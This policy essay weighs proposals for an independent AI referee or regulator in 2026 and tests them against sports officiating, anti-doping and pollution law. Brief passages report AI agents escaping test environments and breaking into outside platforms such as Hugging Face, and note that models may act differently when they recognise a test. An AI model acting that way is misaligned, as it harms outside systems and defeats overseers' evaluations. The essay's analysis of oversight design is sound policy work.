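# Could an independent referee or public-safety regulator for advanced AI work?

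## What is an AI referee, and who is asking for one?

"AI referee" is a popular name for an independent body that would hold the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence to safety rules. By early December 2026, members of Congress, California's governor, academics and the heads of leading AI companies had all proposed such a body, but Congress had not created one. The proposals' backers compared it to familiar overseers, such as sports officials, aviation and nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and Wall Street's self-regulator.

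In an October 2026 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, *AI self-regulation is akin to sports teams refereeing their own games*, Domenico Maceri asked readers to imagine teams officiating their own matches after the league had got rid of its umpires. He wrote that drug companies and banks already answer to the state, and that industries that regulated themselves brought pollution and disease. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the same point when she announced an AI safety bill in November, saying "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

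This argument about conflict of interest is good as far as it goes, since a company that wants to sell a model has an obvious reason to find it safe. But Maceri does not discuss who the umpire would be or whether an outsider could recognise a foul in AI development, and these questions account for most of the difficulty. Some technology leaders also object that it is hard to regulate something nobody entirely understands without losing some of its benefits, as KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* notes.

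### The terms

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains advanced AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the label passes to newer models as they arrive.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks on a closed computer network and count how many it completes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

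Legislators also need a way to separate frontier models from the many less capable ones. One option is a compute threshold, which applies rules to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations). Developers can count operations fairly easily and know the total in advance, though it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would use dollar thresholds instead. It would cover a system if both its training compute cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

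The names for the officials overlap in everyday use. An oversight body is any outside organisation that judges developers against rules, whatever its form. A regulator is a public authority that sets or applies legal requirements and can penalise those who break them. A referee, strictly speaking, judges conduct during play and imposes penalties on the spot. (Representative Sam Liccardo of California uses the word in a narrower sense of his own, in a bill that looks to the safest developer for its standard.)

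### Five jobs under one word

People who call for an AI referee usually group five jobs together: writing the rules, watching what developers do, judging whether they have broken the rules, penalising them if they have, and investigating accidents. A sports referee watches, judges and penalises, but does not normally write the rules or investigate accidents. A single organisation need not do all five jobs in AI either.

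Recommendations that California published in November 2026 show how a government might divide up a referee's jobs. They came from four outside experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after a run of cyberattacks by AI agents. The state would write the baseline standards. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state-licensed private assessors called independent verification organisations would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. After every such order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and revise its safety guidance. The recommendations are advice to the legislature,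 and California has no such shutdown power today.

### Five conditions

Even if the jobs are divided up, it is still unclear whether anyone could do them well. Officiating in sport, aviation and finance depends on the same five conditions, and any proposal for AI can fairly be tested against them.

1. Everyone knows the rules beforehand. A developer has to be able to tell, before it trains or releases a model, what would count as a breach. Drafting such rules is harder than it sounds. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Yet the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and the break-in began inside an OpenAI test.

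2. The official can see breaches. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants mandatory audits, said that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes her.

3. The official does not depend on those under judgement. Auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of leaving companies to hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

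4. Decisions take effect. If a developer can ignore a finding, the finding is only advice.

5. Someone can correct the official's own errors. Stopping a safe model does harm, and passing a dangerous one could do a great deal more.

An order that has to wait for every appeal may come too late, but without court review, an official's mistake would stand. California's experts would let a shutdown order bind the developer immediately while a court reviews it. The developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

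### Why the demand grew in 2026

The demand grew mainly because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, began to access outside systems without authorisation. The Hugging Face break-in was the best-known case, but by November Newsom's office was citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Companies also began to hold back their own work. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The delay may well be costly, but Anthropic alone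 judges whether it is ready, which is the arrangement Maceri complained of. The public was also uneasy. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI had developed too fast. In November's midterm elections, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January, more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

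### The proposals

In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published plans within five weeks of one another. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agree on much. All three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body, under American leadership, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

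Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis's model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Altman has argued since 2023 for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

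At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee), speed limits on AI systems that improve AI systems, and a pace of development that safety work can match. According to Common Dreams, the speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successors.

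In July it still looked possible that the industry and the Trump administration would settle on a FINRA-style body, a possibility discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Congress has since moved towards a government regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in the first week of December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

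The bills differ most over who would oversee AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before a company used them internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Trahan's bill has no binding federal safety standards, so it is the weakest on the first of the five conditions. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Their main worry is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once.

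Two other designs are modeled on older agencies. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, would like a five-member commission independent of the president, but doubts that Congress can still create one after recent Supreme Court decisions. Independence from the president matters because officials can depend on politicians as well as on companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a public charter, much as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not yet define "AI company".

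| Who | When | Model | Main powers | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Since 2023 | IAEA | Inspect the most powerful systems | International | OpenAI's public statements |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | June and November 2026 | FAA | Require tests; block unsafe models; impose a wait before models help build successors | National | Constantin; Common Dreams |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | July 2026 | FINRA | Vet models before release; slow the industry if needed | National, US-led | Constantin |
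| Lieu and Moran, AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Emergency power for Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown; fine up to $20 million a day for defiance | National | Broadband Breakfast |
| Sunstein | September 2026 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Left open, from weak to very strong | National | Sunstein |
| Jayapal, National AI Charter Act | October 2026 | Bank charters | Grant or refuse the right to operate; approve high-risk systems | National | Broadband Breakfast |
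| Newsom's experts | November 2026 | State standards, licensed assessors | Require testing; order an emergency halt; cap AI self-improvement | State | Random Lengths News; UA.News |
| Trahan, FRONTIER Act | Revised November 2026 | Commerce regulator, private assessors | Require evaluations; block dangerous models | National | Hashim and colleagues |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, SAFE AI Act | Outline November, draft December 2026 | Commerce regulator, government evaluators | Set standards; block release; limit growth in capabilities | National | Hashim and colleagues |
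| Schiff, MONITOR Act | Week of 4 December 2026 | Licensing | Approve each advanced model before release | National | Hashim and colleagues |

President Trump wants no new regulator and has encouraged "self-policing" under a voluntary accord that he and six technology chief executives signed in September. But the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

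Some critics doubt that any case-by-case regulator could work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a given model will pose. They warn that regulators may approve models anyway, and that the companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If Westover and Sheffield are right about the science, the second condition fails, and independence and strong penalties would not make up for it.

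Other critics distrust the companies' motives. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more than the draft did. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of the essay's proposals but did not expect Anthropic to lobby for them. To test this, he suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it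 supports it.

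## What makes sports referees work, and does AI offer the same conditions?

Maceri was thinking of the official on the field when he compared AI companies to teams without umpires, but players obey that official because of a good deal of organisation off the field. In English professional football (soccer), for example, different bodies write the rules, supply the referees and punish misconduct that no referee could see.

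### How football divides the work

The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes the laws of football. The English, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish associations have one vote each, FIFA has four on behalf of the other 207 national associations, and clubs have none. Changing a law requires a three-quarters majority, or six of the eight votes, and can only happen at the annual general meeting.

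A separate company, Professional Game Match Officials Limited (PGMOL), trains the referees and chooses who takes charge of each match, according to FourFourTwo's *Who are the PGMOL?*. The Premier League's *Learn about Professional Game Match Officials* lists the company's funders as the Premier League (the top division), the English Football League (the divisions below) and the Football Association (the FA, the national governing body). The clubs own the Premier League, so they help to pay the referees. But they pay collectively, and a club that dislikes a referee's decisions can't hire a friendlier one for its next match.

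Clubs consent to all this when they enter the competition. The FA's *Rules of the Association* (2026) require every member club to play by the laws of the game. The Premier League's rule book is a contract between the league and its 20 clubs, and 14 of them must agree to any change, according to the Premier League's *Governance*. The league distributes the broadcasting money, so clubs have a strong reason to stay and accept decisions they hate.

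During a match, penalties take effect at once, and a player who gets a red card leaves the field. The FA's *Law 5 The Referee* (2026) gives the referee full authority to enforce the laws and the final decision on the facts of play, including whether a goal counts. The referee's powers begin at the pre-match inspection, so a player who commits a serious enough offence before kick-off cannot play in the match.

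In football, the league's board investigates hidden misconduct and can refer a case to an independent commission, which can impose fines and sporting penalties. In November 2023, a commission took ten points from Everton for overspending in a period that had ended in mid-2022, and an appeal board cut the penalty to six the following February. This process is much slower than a red card because somebody first has to go through the accounts and hear the club's defence.

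### How independent officials go wrong

Independence from the teams does not make a referee accurate. In *Favoritism under social pressure*, Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005) studied how much time Spanish referees added for stoppages at the end of about 750 matches from two top-division seasons. This decision is largely at the referee's discretion. Referees added almost two minutes less when the home team led by one goal than when it trailed by one. The bias disappeared in matches that were not close, where a few more minutes would hardly matter. It also varied with the size and make-up of the crowd, so Garicano and colleagues concluded that referees, without being bribed, were trying to satisfy the spectators.

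*Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of 9,018 matches in six European leagues in which the pattern persisted. Referees allowed 44 seconds less play when the home team led by a goal than when the away team did, and the gap was 50 seconds with a crowd present. *Favoritism under Multiple Sources of Social Pressure* argues that pressure on referees may come from the host club's organisation as well as from spectators.

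Economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers looked for racial bias in the fouls that National Basketball Association (NBA) referees called. After accounting for differences in how often players foul and how strict referees are, they found that the gap between black and white players' fouls changed with the racial make-up of the three-person refereeing crew. A player received 0.182 more fouls per 48 minutes, about 4% of the average foul rate, when the whole crew was of the other race than when it was of his own. They thought this was large enough to noticeably affect a team's chance of winning. The NBA disputed the research and released its own study, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Study indicates racial bias in NBA refereeing* (2007) reported.

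The original study made the front page of *The New York Times* in May 2007, which created a natural experiment. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) repeated the analysis for the seasons just before and just after the publicity.

| Seasons, by starting year | Extra fouls per 48 minutes under a crew entirely of the other race | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
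| 2003–2006 (before publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The bias seems to have vanished, but the evidence for a change is weaker than it looks in the table. The drop between the last two periods is significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% confidence interval would barely include zero change.

It is also unclear why the bias fell. Turnover is an unlikely explanation, because 55 of the 66 referees who worked regularly before the publicity carried on afterwards, and those who left had been no more biased than the rest. League administrators told the researchers that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. In 2014, Pope and colleagues thought that referees had most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the problem. The later journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* also allows that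 players may have adjusted, or that referees may have responded to institutional pressure. If publicity was the cause, outsiders reduced a bias that the league's own supervision had not. They could detect it because basketball's published match records list each player's fouls and name the officials.

Tim Donaghy was a corrupt NBA referee who gave a gambler inside tips, including on games he was refereeing. His associates paid him $2,000 for each correct prediction, and he lost nothing when he was wrong, according to Harvard Law School's *2007 NBA Ref Scandal Back in Play* (2019). The FBI, not the league, uncovered the scheme. Donaghy pleaded guilty in August 2007 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and transmitting betting information, and a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, as CBS News' *Game Over For Crooked Ex-NBA Ref* reported.

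People still dispute whether Donaghy also fixed games. The NBA hired Lawrence Pedowitz, a former federal prosecutor, to review its officiating. He found no wrongdoing by other referees and no evidence that Donaghy's calls had changed a result, and he recommended an integrity hotline, according to The Washington Times (2008). ESPN reached a different conclusion in 2019, putting the odds against an unbiased referee making the same calls at 6,155 to 1. That is strong circumstantial evidence, though it can't show what Donaghy intended on any one call.

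### What video review changed

The Premier League adopted video review in the 2019/20 season, after its clubs voted for it unanimously. A video assistant referee (VAR) watches replays and may step in only over a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident. The VAR may review only certain decisions, such as goals, penalties and red cards. The referee on the field still makes the final decision.

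Video review has helped. Walker and colleagues cite a study of 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which the share of correct decisions on match-changing incidents rose from 92.1% to 98.3%. But the study excluded incidents on which expert referees disagreed, so the figures describe the easier cases. Motion-capture tests described in the University of Bath's *Motion capture reveals why VAR in football struggles with offside decisions* suggest that video review is good at preventing obvious mistakes but not precise enough to get every call right. Video review also does not address the bias that Garicano and colleagues found, because added time is not reviewable.

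Walker and colleagues also looked at the 250 times in 1,520 Premier League matches when a video assistant sent the referee to the pitch-side monitor. Referees reversed their decision in 95% of these cases, excluding five incidents they had not seen the first time. Video assistants may be picking out real mistakes, as they are supposed to, or referees may be deferring to them. The data don't show which explanation is right. Walker and colleagues found no effect of crowd size or score, but referees stood by their original decision only 12 times, which is too few to rule one out.

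The video assistants make mistakes too. A five-member panel, mostly former players and coaches, reviews the major incidents every week. It counted 38 video-review errors in 2022/23, 31 in 2023/24, 18 in 2024/25 and 25 in 2025/26, according to a BBC Sport report reposted by Adom Online. The league does not publish the panel's findings during the season, and the totals leave out refereeing errors too small to meet the threshold for intervention, as Sports Illustrated's *2025–26 Premier League Table Without Every Official VAR Error* notes.

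### Anti-doping, a closer comparison

An AI overseer's job would look more like a drug tester's than a football referee's. Football referees judge conduct that a whole stadium can see, but drug testers look for hidden doping by athletes who have good reason to learn how the tests work.

Governments and the Olympic movement set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999, after customs officers stopped a cycling team's employee driving a carload of drugs to the 1998 Tour de France. The two each provide half of WADA's core funding. WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, publishes a yearly list of banned substances and methods, and accredits laboratories. National anti-doping agencies and international sports federations do most of the testing and bring most of the cases. WADA can appeal against their decisions to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

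Drug testers arrive without notice, at competitions and between them. Top athletes must name a place where testers can find them for one hour each day, and three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation. An official watches the athlete produce a urine sample, which the athlete divides between two sealed bottles. The laboratory identifies the sample only by a code number. If the first bottle tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to test the second. Anti-doping agencies can store samples for up to ten years and retest them as methods improve. They also track athletes' blood values over time, which can reveal the effects of doping even after the drug has left the body.

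Even so, the tests seem to miss a lot of doping. Ulrich and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, questioned athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships using a method that hid what any individual had admitted. They estimated that about 44% had doped in the previous year, while about 0.5% of the drug tests at the event came back positive. The survey figure may be too high if athletes misunderstood the instructions, and one test cannot cover a year of drug use. But these problems seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Some drugs were designed to evade the tests. American testers learned of one such steroid, THG, in 2003, when a coach anonymously sent them a used syringe.

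Russia went further and corrupted the testing itself. In 2014, the runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, told German television about systematic doping. He had been writing to WADA for years, but WADA said it had no power at the time to investigate inside Russia. In 2016, Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer commissioned by WADA to investigate, reported that the scheme had benefited more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports. The Moscow laboratory had recorded positive samples as negative on the sports ministry's instructions. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, and the security service opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that clean urine could go in. WADA imposed four years of sanctions in 2019, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport halved.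 Many Russian athletes still competed at the next two Olympics, without their flag or anthem.

The dispute over Chinese swimmers was about officials' decision not to act. In early 2021, 23 elite swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, after a meet in China. China's anti-doping agency concluded that a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. It did not suspend the swimmers or announce the case, and WADA chose not to appeal. The case became public only in April 2024, when *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD reported it. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA asked to review its conduct, found no favouritism and called the decision not to appeal reasonable, though he criticised how the Chinese agency had handled the case. The head of the US Anti-Doping Agency was not persuaded, and the US government withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA,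 about $3.6 million.

WADA may well have been right about the swimmers, but its critics had little reason to accept its conclusion because it had decided in private and then picked its own reviewer, much as the NBA had after Donaghy. The American response also shows that a government can use its contribution to an overseer's budget as leverage, whether or not its complaint is fair.

### The five conditions applied to AI

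Sport supports Maceri's main point. Leagues with huge sums at stake do not let clubs judge their own matches, and everyone can see that the referee belongs to neither team. An outside AI assessor would be visibly independent in the same way, unlike a developer's own safety staff. The rest of the analogy is much weaker.

**Known rules.** Football's lawmakers make small changes to a settled text and have thousands of matches a year to learn from. AI has no such text, and the federal bills would mostly create a regulator to write one. WADA's list suggests one way to write rules for a field that keeps changing. It bans named substances and also unnamed ones with a similar structure or effect, so a chemist can't get around it by altering a molecule. An AI rule could forbid releasing any model that gives serious help with biological weapons, however it does so. Such a rule would be harder to evade,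 but developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether their models complied.

**Visible breaches.** AI training takes place on private computers, and dangerous conduct can occur before any release, as it did when an OpenAI test led to the Hugging Face break-in. Embedded evaluators would be a little like drug testers who arrive between competitions. But a drug-testing laboratory usually knows which molecules to look for, while AI evaluators may not know which abilities to test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. If the developer supplies the copy of the model, the computers and the activity logs, a dishonest one could also swap the sample, as in the Russian case. Assessors might do better if they kept secure copies of models and logs to retest later, as anti-doping agencies do with urine, though a late finding would not undo harm from a model already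 in use.

**Independence.** Football's arrangement looks easy enough to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the assessors. A field experiment in India supports this approach, because pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them. For now, though, the White House has told developers to hire their own auditors. Even with pooled funding, officials who held up a popular model would face angry users, investors and politicians, who have much more power over them than a football crowd has over a referee. Donaghy's case suggests that a regulator would also need strict rules on trading, because insiders could make a lot of money from knowing in advance that it would block a major release.

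The biggest difference is probably that a sports league can enforce its referees' decisions, and AI has no equivalent of the league. A red card works because the league controls the only match that counts, and a club thrown out of the league has nowhere comparable to play. A developer barred from releasing an AI model could still use it internally to write software or help build the next model. Signing a voluntary accord is a bit like joining a competition, but a company can leave an accord and keep its product. Schiff's proposal to license each advanced model would come closer to a league's power of exclusion, but an American licence would not stop a developer abroad from releasing the same kind of model there.

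**Correcting errors.** Football can tolerate many refereeing mistakes. The Premier League plays 380 matches a season, so its panel can count mistakes and see whether they are falling. Developers release far fewer frontier models, so an AI overseer might work for years before anyone could estimate its error rate. Outsiders could help find errors, as they did in basketball, but only if the overseer published enough of its decisions and evidence for them to check.

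Football also makes most decisions final so that the match can continue. That suits a game in which a mistake loses a team some points, but if an AI overseer wrongly approved a dangerous model, people who had never heard of the developer might suffer. Law 5 frees match officials from liability for injuries and losses that their decisions cause, and clubs and players accept this when they enter the competition. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-driven cyberattack never agreed to such terms. It would need a way to challenge the model's approval, and football gives no such right to people outside the game.

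## Should the rules be fixed, or set by the safest developer?

In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo (2026), a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, defines a regulator as an authority that sets safety rules in advance and keeps products that fail them out of the US market. His referee would instead identify the safest products companies already make and judge the rest by that standard. This is almost the opposite of a football referee, who applies rules that others set before the match.

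Liccardo doubts that anyone could write good fixed rules today. Developers can't predict or explain everything their models do, criminals can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and tests are not very reliable. He also thinks a standard that moves with the industry suits a fast-changing technology better than a fixed standard does.

### How the proposal would work

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would define the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and then identify the models that met them. A developer whose model met the standard in one category would gain a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability under state law for that category. As developers improved, CAISI would raise the standard.

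The protection is valuable only if state law is a burden. Liccardo expects public worry about AI to push states into tougher laws, which would make companies more eager to qualify. Banks, drug manufacturers and other companies that use AI would still answer to their existing regulators.

Liccardo described an earlier version to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* in March. An independent body of experts, appointed on a bipartisan basis, would have written standards, starting with housing, insurance and banking. Courts could have consulted the standards when deciding whether a company was negligent, and companies that met them could have earned preemption. The May version gives the job to CAISI, part of an administration that Liccardo does not trust to leave it alone. He asks for "fire walls on political influence", but the March design probably protected independence better.

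Liccardo wrote in May that he was introducing a bill, but gave no number or text. It was not among the three leading bills in Congress in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September he was urging Congress to pass the legislation of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, sponsored with Trahan, relies on requirements that apply to every developer of a given size. Liccardo had already called such measures good first steps, so he may not have changed his mind. His op-ed leaves important details open, including whether the single best developer or the best few would set the standard, and how often it would change.

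### An example with three developers

Suppose CAISI scores the safeguards of three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, from 0 to 100. It sets the bar in each category at the highest score. Protection in one category saves a developer $100 million in legal costs per round.

| Round and category | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cybersecurity | 80 (protected) | 65 | 50 | 80 |
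| 1, privacy | 55 | 75 (protected) | 50 | 75 |
| 2, cybersecurity | 80 | 85 (protected) | 50 | 85 |
| 2, privacy | 75 (protected) | 75 (protected) | 50 | 75 |

After the first round, Alder spends $40 million to match Birch's privacy safeguards. Birch spends $60 million on cybersecurity and aims above 80 in case Alder improves too. Catching up would cost Cedar $150 million in either category, which is more than a round of protection is worth, so Cedar does nothing.

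Two of the three developers have become safer, which is the "race to the top" that Liccardo wants. But Alder has lost its cybersecurity protection even though its safeguards are as good as before. Cedar, the least safe of the three, has no new reason to improve, because raising its score to 70 would gain it nothing. It still has whatever incentive state law already gave it.

Developers in this example also only learn where the bar is after CAISI has scored their rivals, so the scheme does badly on the first of the five conditions, that everyone knows the rules beforehand. CAISI could fix this by announcing each bar one round before it applies. Alder would then have kept its protection in round two and had time to catch up.

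### Yardstick competition

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Andrei Shleifer, 1985) analyses rules like this for similar local monopolies whose regulator does not know how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator lets each company charge whatever it spends, no company has a reason to economise. Shleifer proposed setting each company's price at the average unit cost of the other companies.

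A company that sells q units at price p, with a unit cost of c, earns (p − c) × q, minus whatever it spends on reducing c. Its own costs have no effect on p, so every penny it cuts from c earns it q pennies. It will keep cutting until removing another penny would cost more than q pennies, which is also the point where further cuts stop being worthwhile for society. A separate payment, based on what the other companies spent on cutting costs, keeps it from making a loss. The regulator can get this efficient result without knowing how far costs could be cut.

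That would be useful in AI, where nobody knows what is achievable either. A regulator can read costs from a company's accounts, but there is no comparable figure for safety. The incentives also differ, because Shleifer's companies profit from every penny they save, while Liccardo's developers gain nothing more once they reach the bar. Alder scored 80 for cybersecurity in the first round, when 66 would have been enough.

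Comparisons also need enough similar companies. The water regulator in England and Wales compares companies to set prices, so competition officials reviewing a merger of large water companies must consider whether losing one would make the comparisons worse. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they differ a good deal in their products and customers.

### The Clean Air Act precedent

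American air pollution law has based standards on the best performers since 1990. The 1970 Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants enough to protect health with "an ample margin of safety". Scientists often couldn't say what level was safe, and in 20 years the EPA set limits for only seven such pollutants.

Congress then listed 189 pollutants and changed how limits are set. Limits for existing plants must now be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants in their industry, or by the best five if the industry has fewer than 30. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

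This is good evidence for Liccardo's view that officials can make progress by comparison when they don't know enough to set a safe level directly. But an average of the best five frontier developers would include most of the industry, so CAISI would need something closer to the rule for new plants.

The EPA also calculates limits one pollutant at a time, so a plant may have to match one competitor on mercury and another on acid gases. Manufacturers complained that no plant was best at everything, but a federal appeals court upheld the method in 2016. Liccardo's categories could cause a similar problem. Close monitoring of users' conversations helps a developer catch hackers but reduces privacy, so perhaps no single model could meet both standards.

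Another drawback of basing rules on the safest developer is that companies can feel punished for complying early, as some brick manufacturers did. The EPA set limits for brick kilns in 2003, and a court threw them out in 2007 for being too lax. By then, these manufacturers had already installed pollution controls, and the EPA used their cleaner kilns to help set stricter limits in 2015. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to adopt an expensive safeguard if it expected to have to keep it in every later model.

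The Clean Air Act's limits are compulsory, unlike those in Liccardo's plan. A polluting plant can't choose, as Cedar does, to reject the limits and accept the legal risk under state law.

### When the best is not good enough

Suppose a model needs a cybersecurity score of 90 before it is reasonably safe to release. None of the three developers reaches that score, yet Birch gains legal protection. Liccardo accepts that his approach would not eliminate the risk, and he could fairly reply that nobody yet knows what score would be safe enough. But that uncertainty is a better argument for requiring developers to follow the best known practice than for giving legal protection to those that do.

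American courts have been wary of treating industry practice as proof of safety. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new safety device.

Medical device law is an even closer parallel. In 1996, the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The court reasoned that the FDA had checked for equivalence, not safety. In 2008, the court blocked a similar suit over a catheter that had passed the FDA's full safety review. Congress could write a different rule for AI, but Liccardo would give developers the same protection from lawsuits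 as the catheter maker on the basis of the weaker kind of review.

One remedy is to combine the moving standard with a fixed minimum. The Clean Air Act does this by requiring the EPA to review the remaining health risk within eight years of setting a limit, and to tighten the limit if the margin of safety is still too small. As a backstop, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

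Another option is to drop the legal shield and keep Liccardo's method of finding the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's frontier AI law for letting a company write its own safety plan and weaken it later by publishing a new one. The advocacy group wants federal agencies to be able to identify the industry's best practices and hold companies to them. This looks like the more promising use of relative standards, because Cedar would have to improve and Birch would not get immunity just for being the best of several poor performers.

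### Collusion and gaming

Alder and Birch could both do better by agreeing not to compete. If Birch stopped at 80 in cybersecurity and Alder matched Birch's 75 in privacy, each would hold both protections and neither would have to improve again. Shleifer recognised that collusion could defeat his scheme, and carmakers have colluded in a similar way. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

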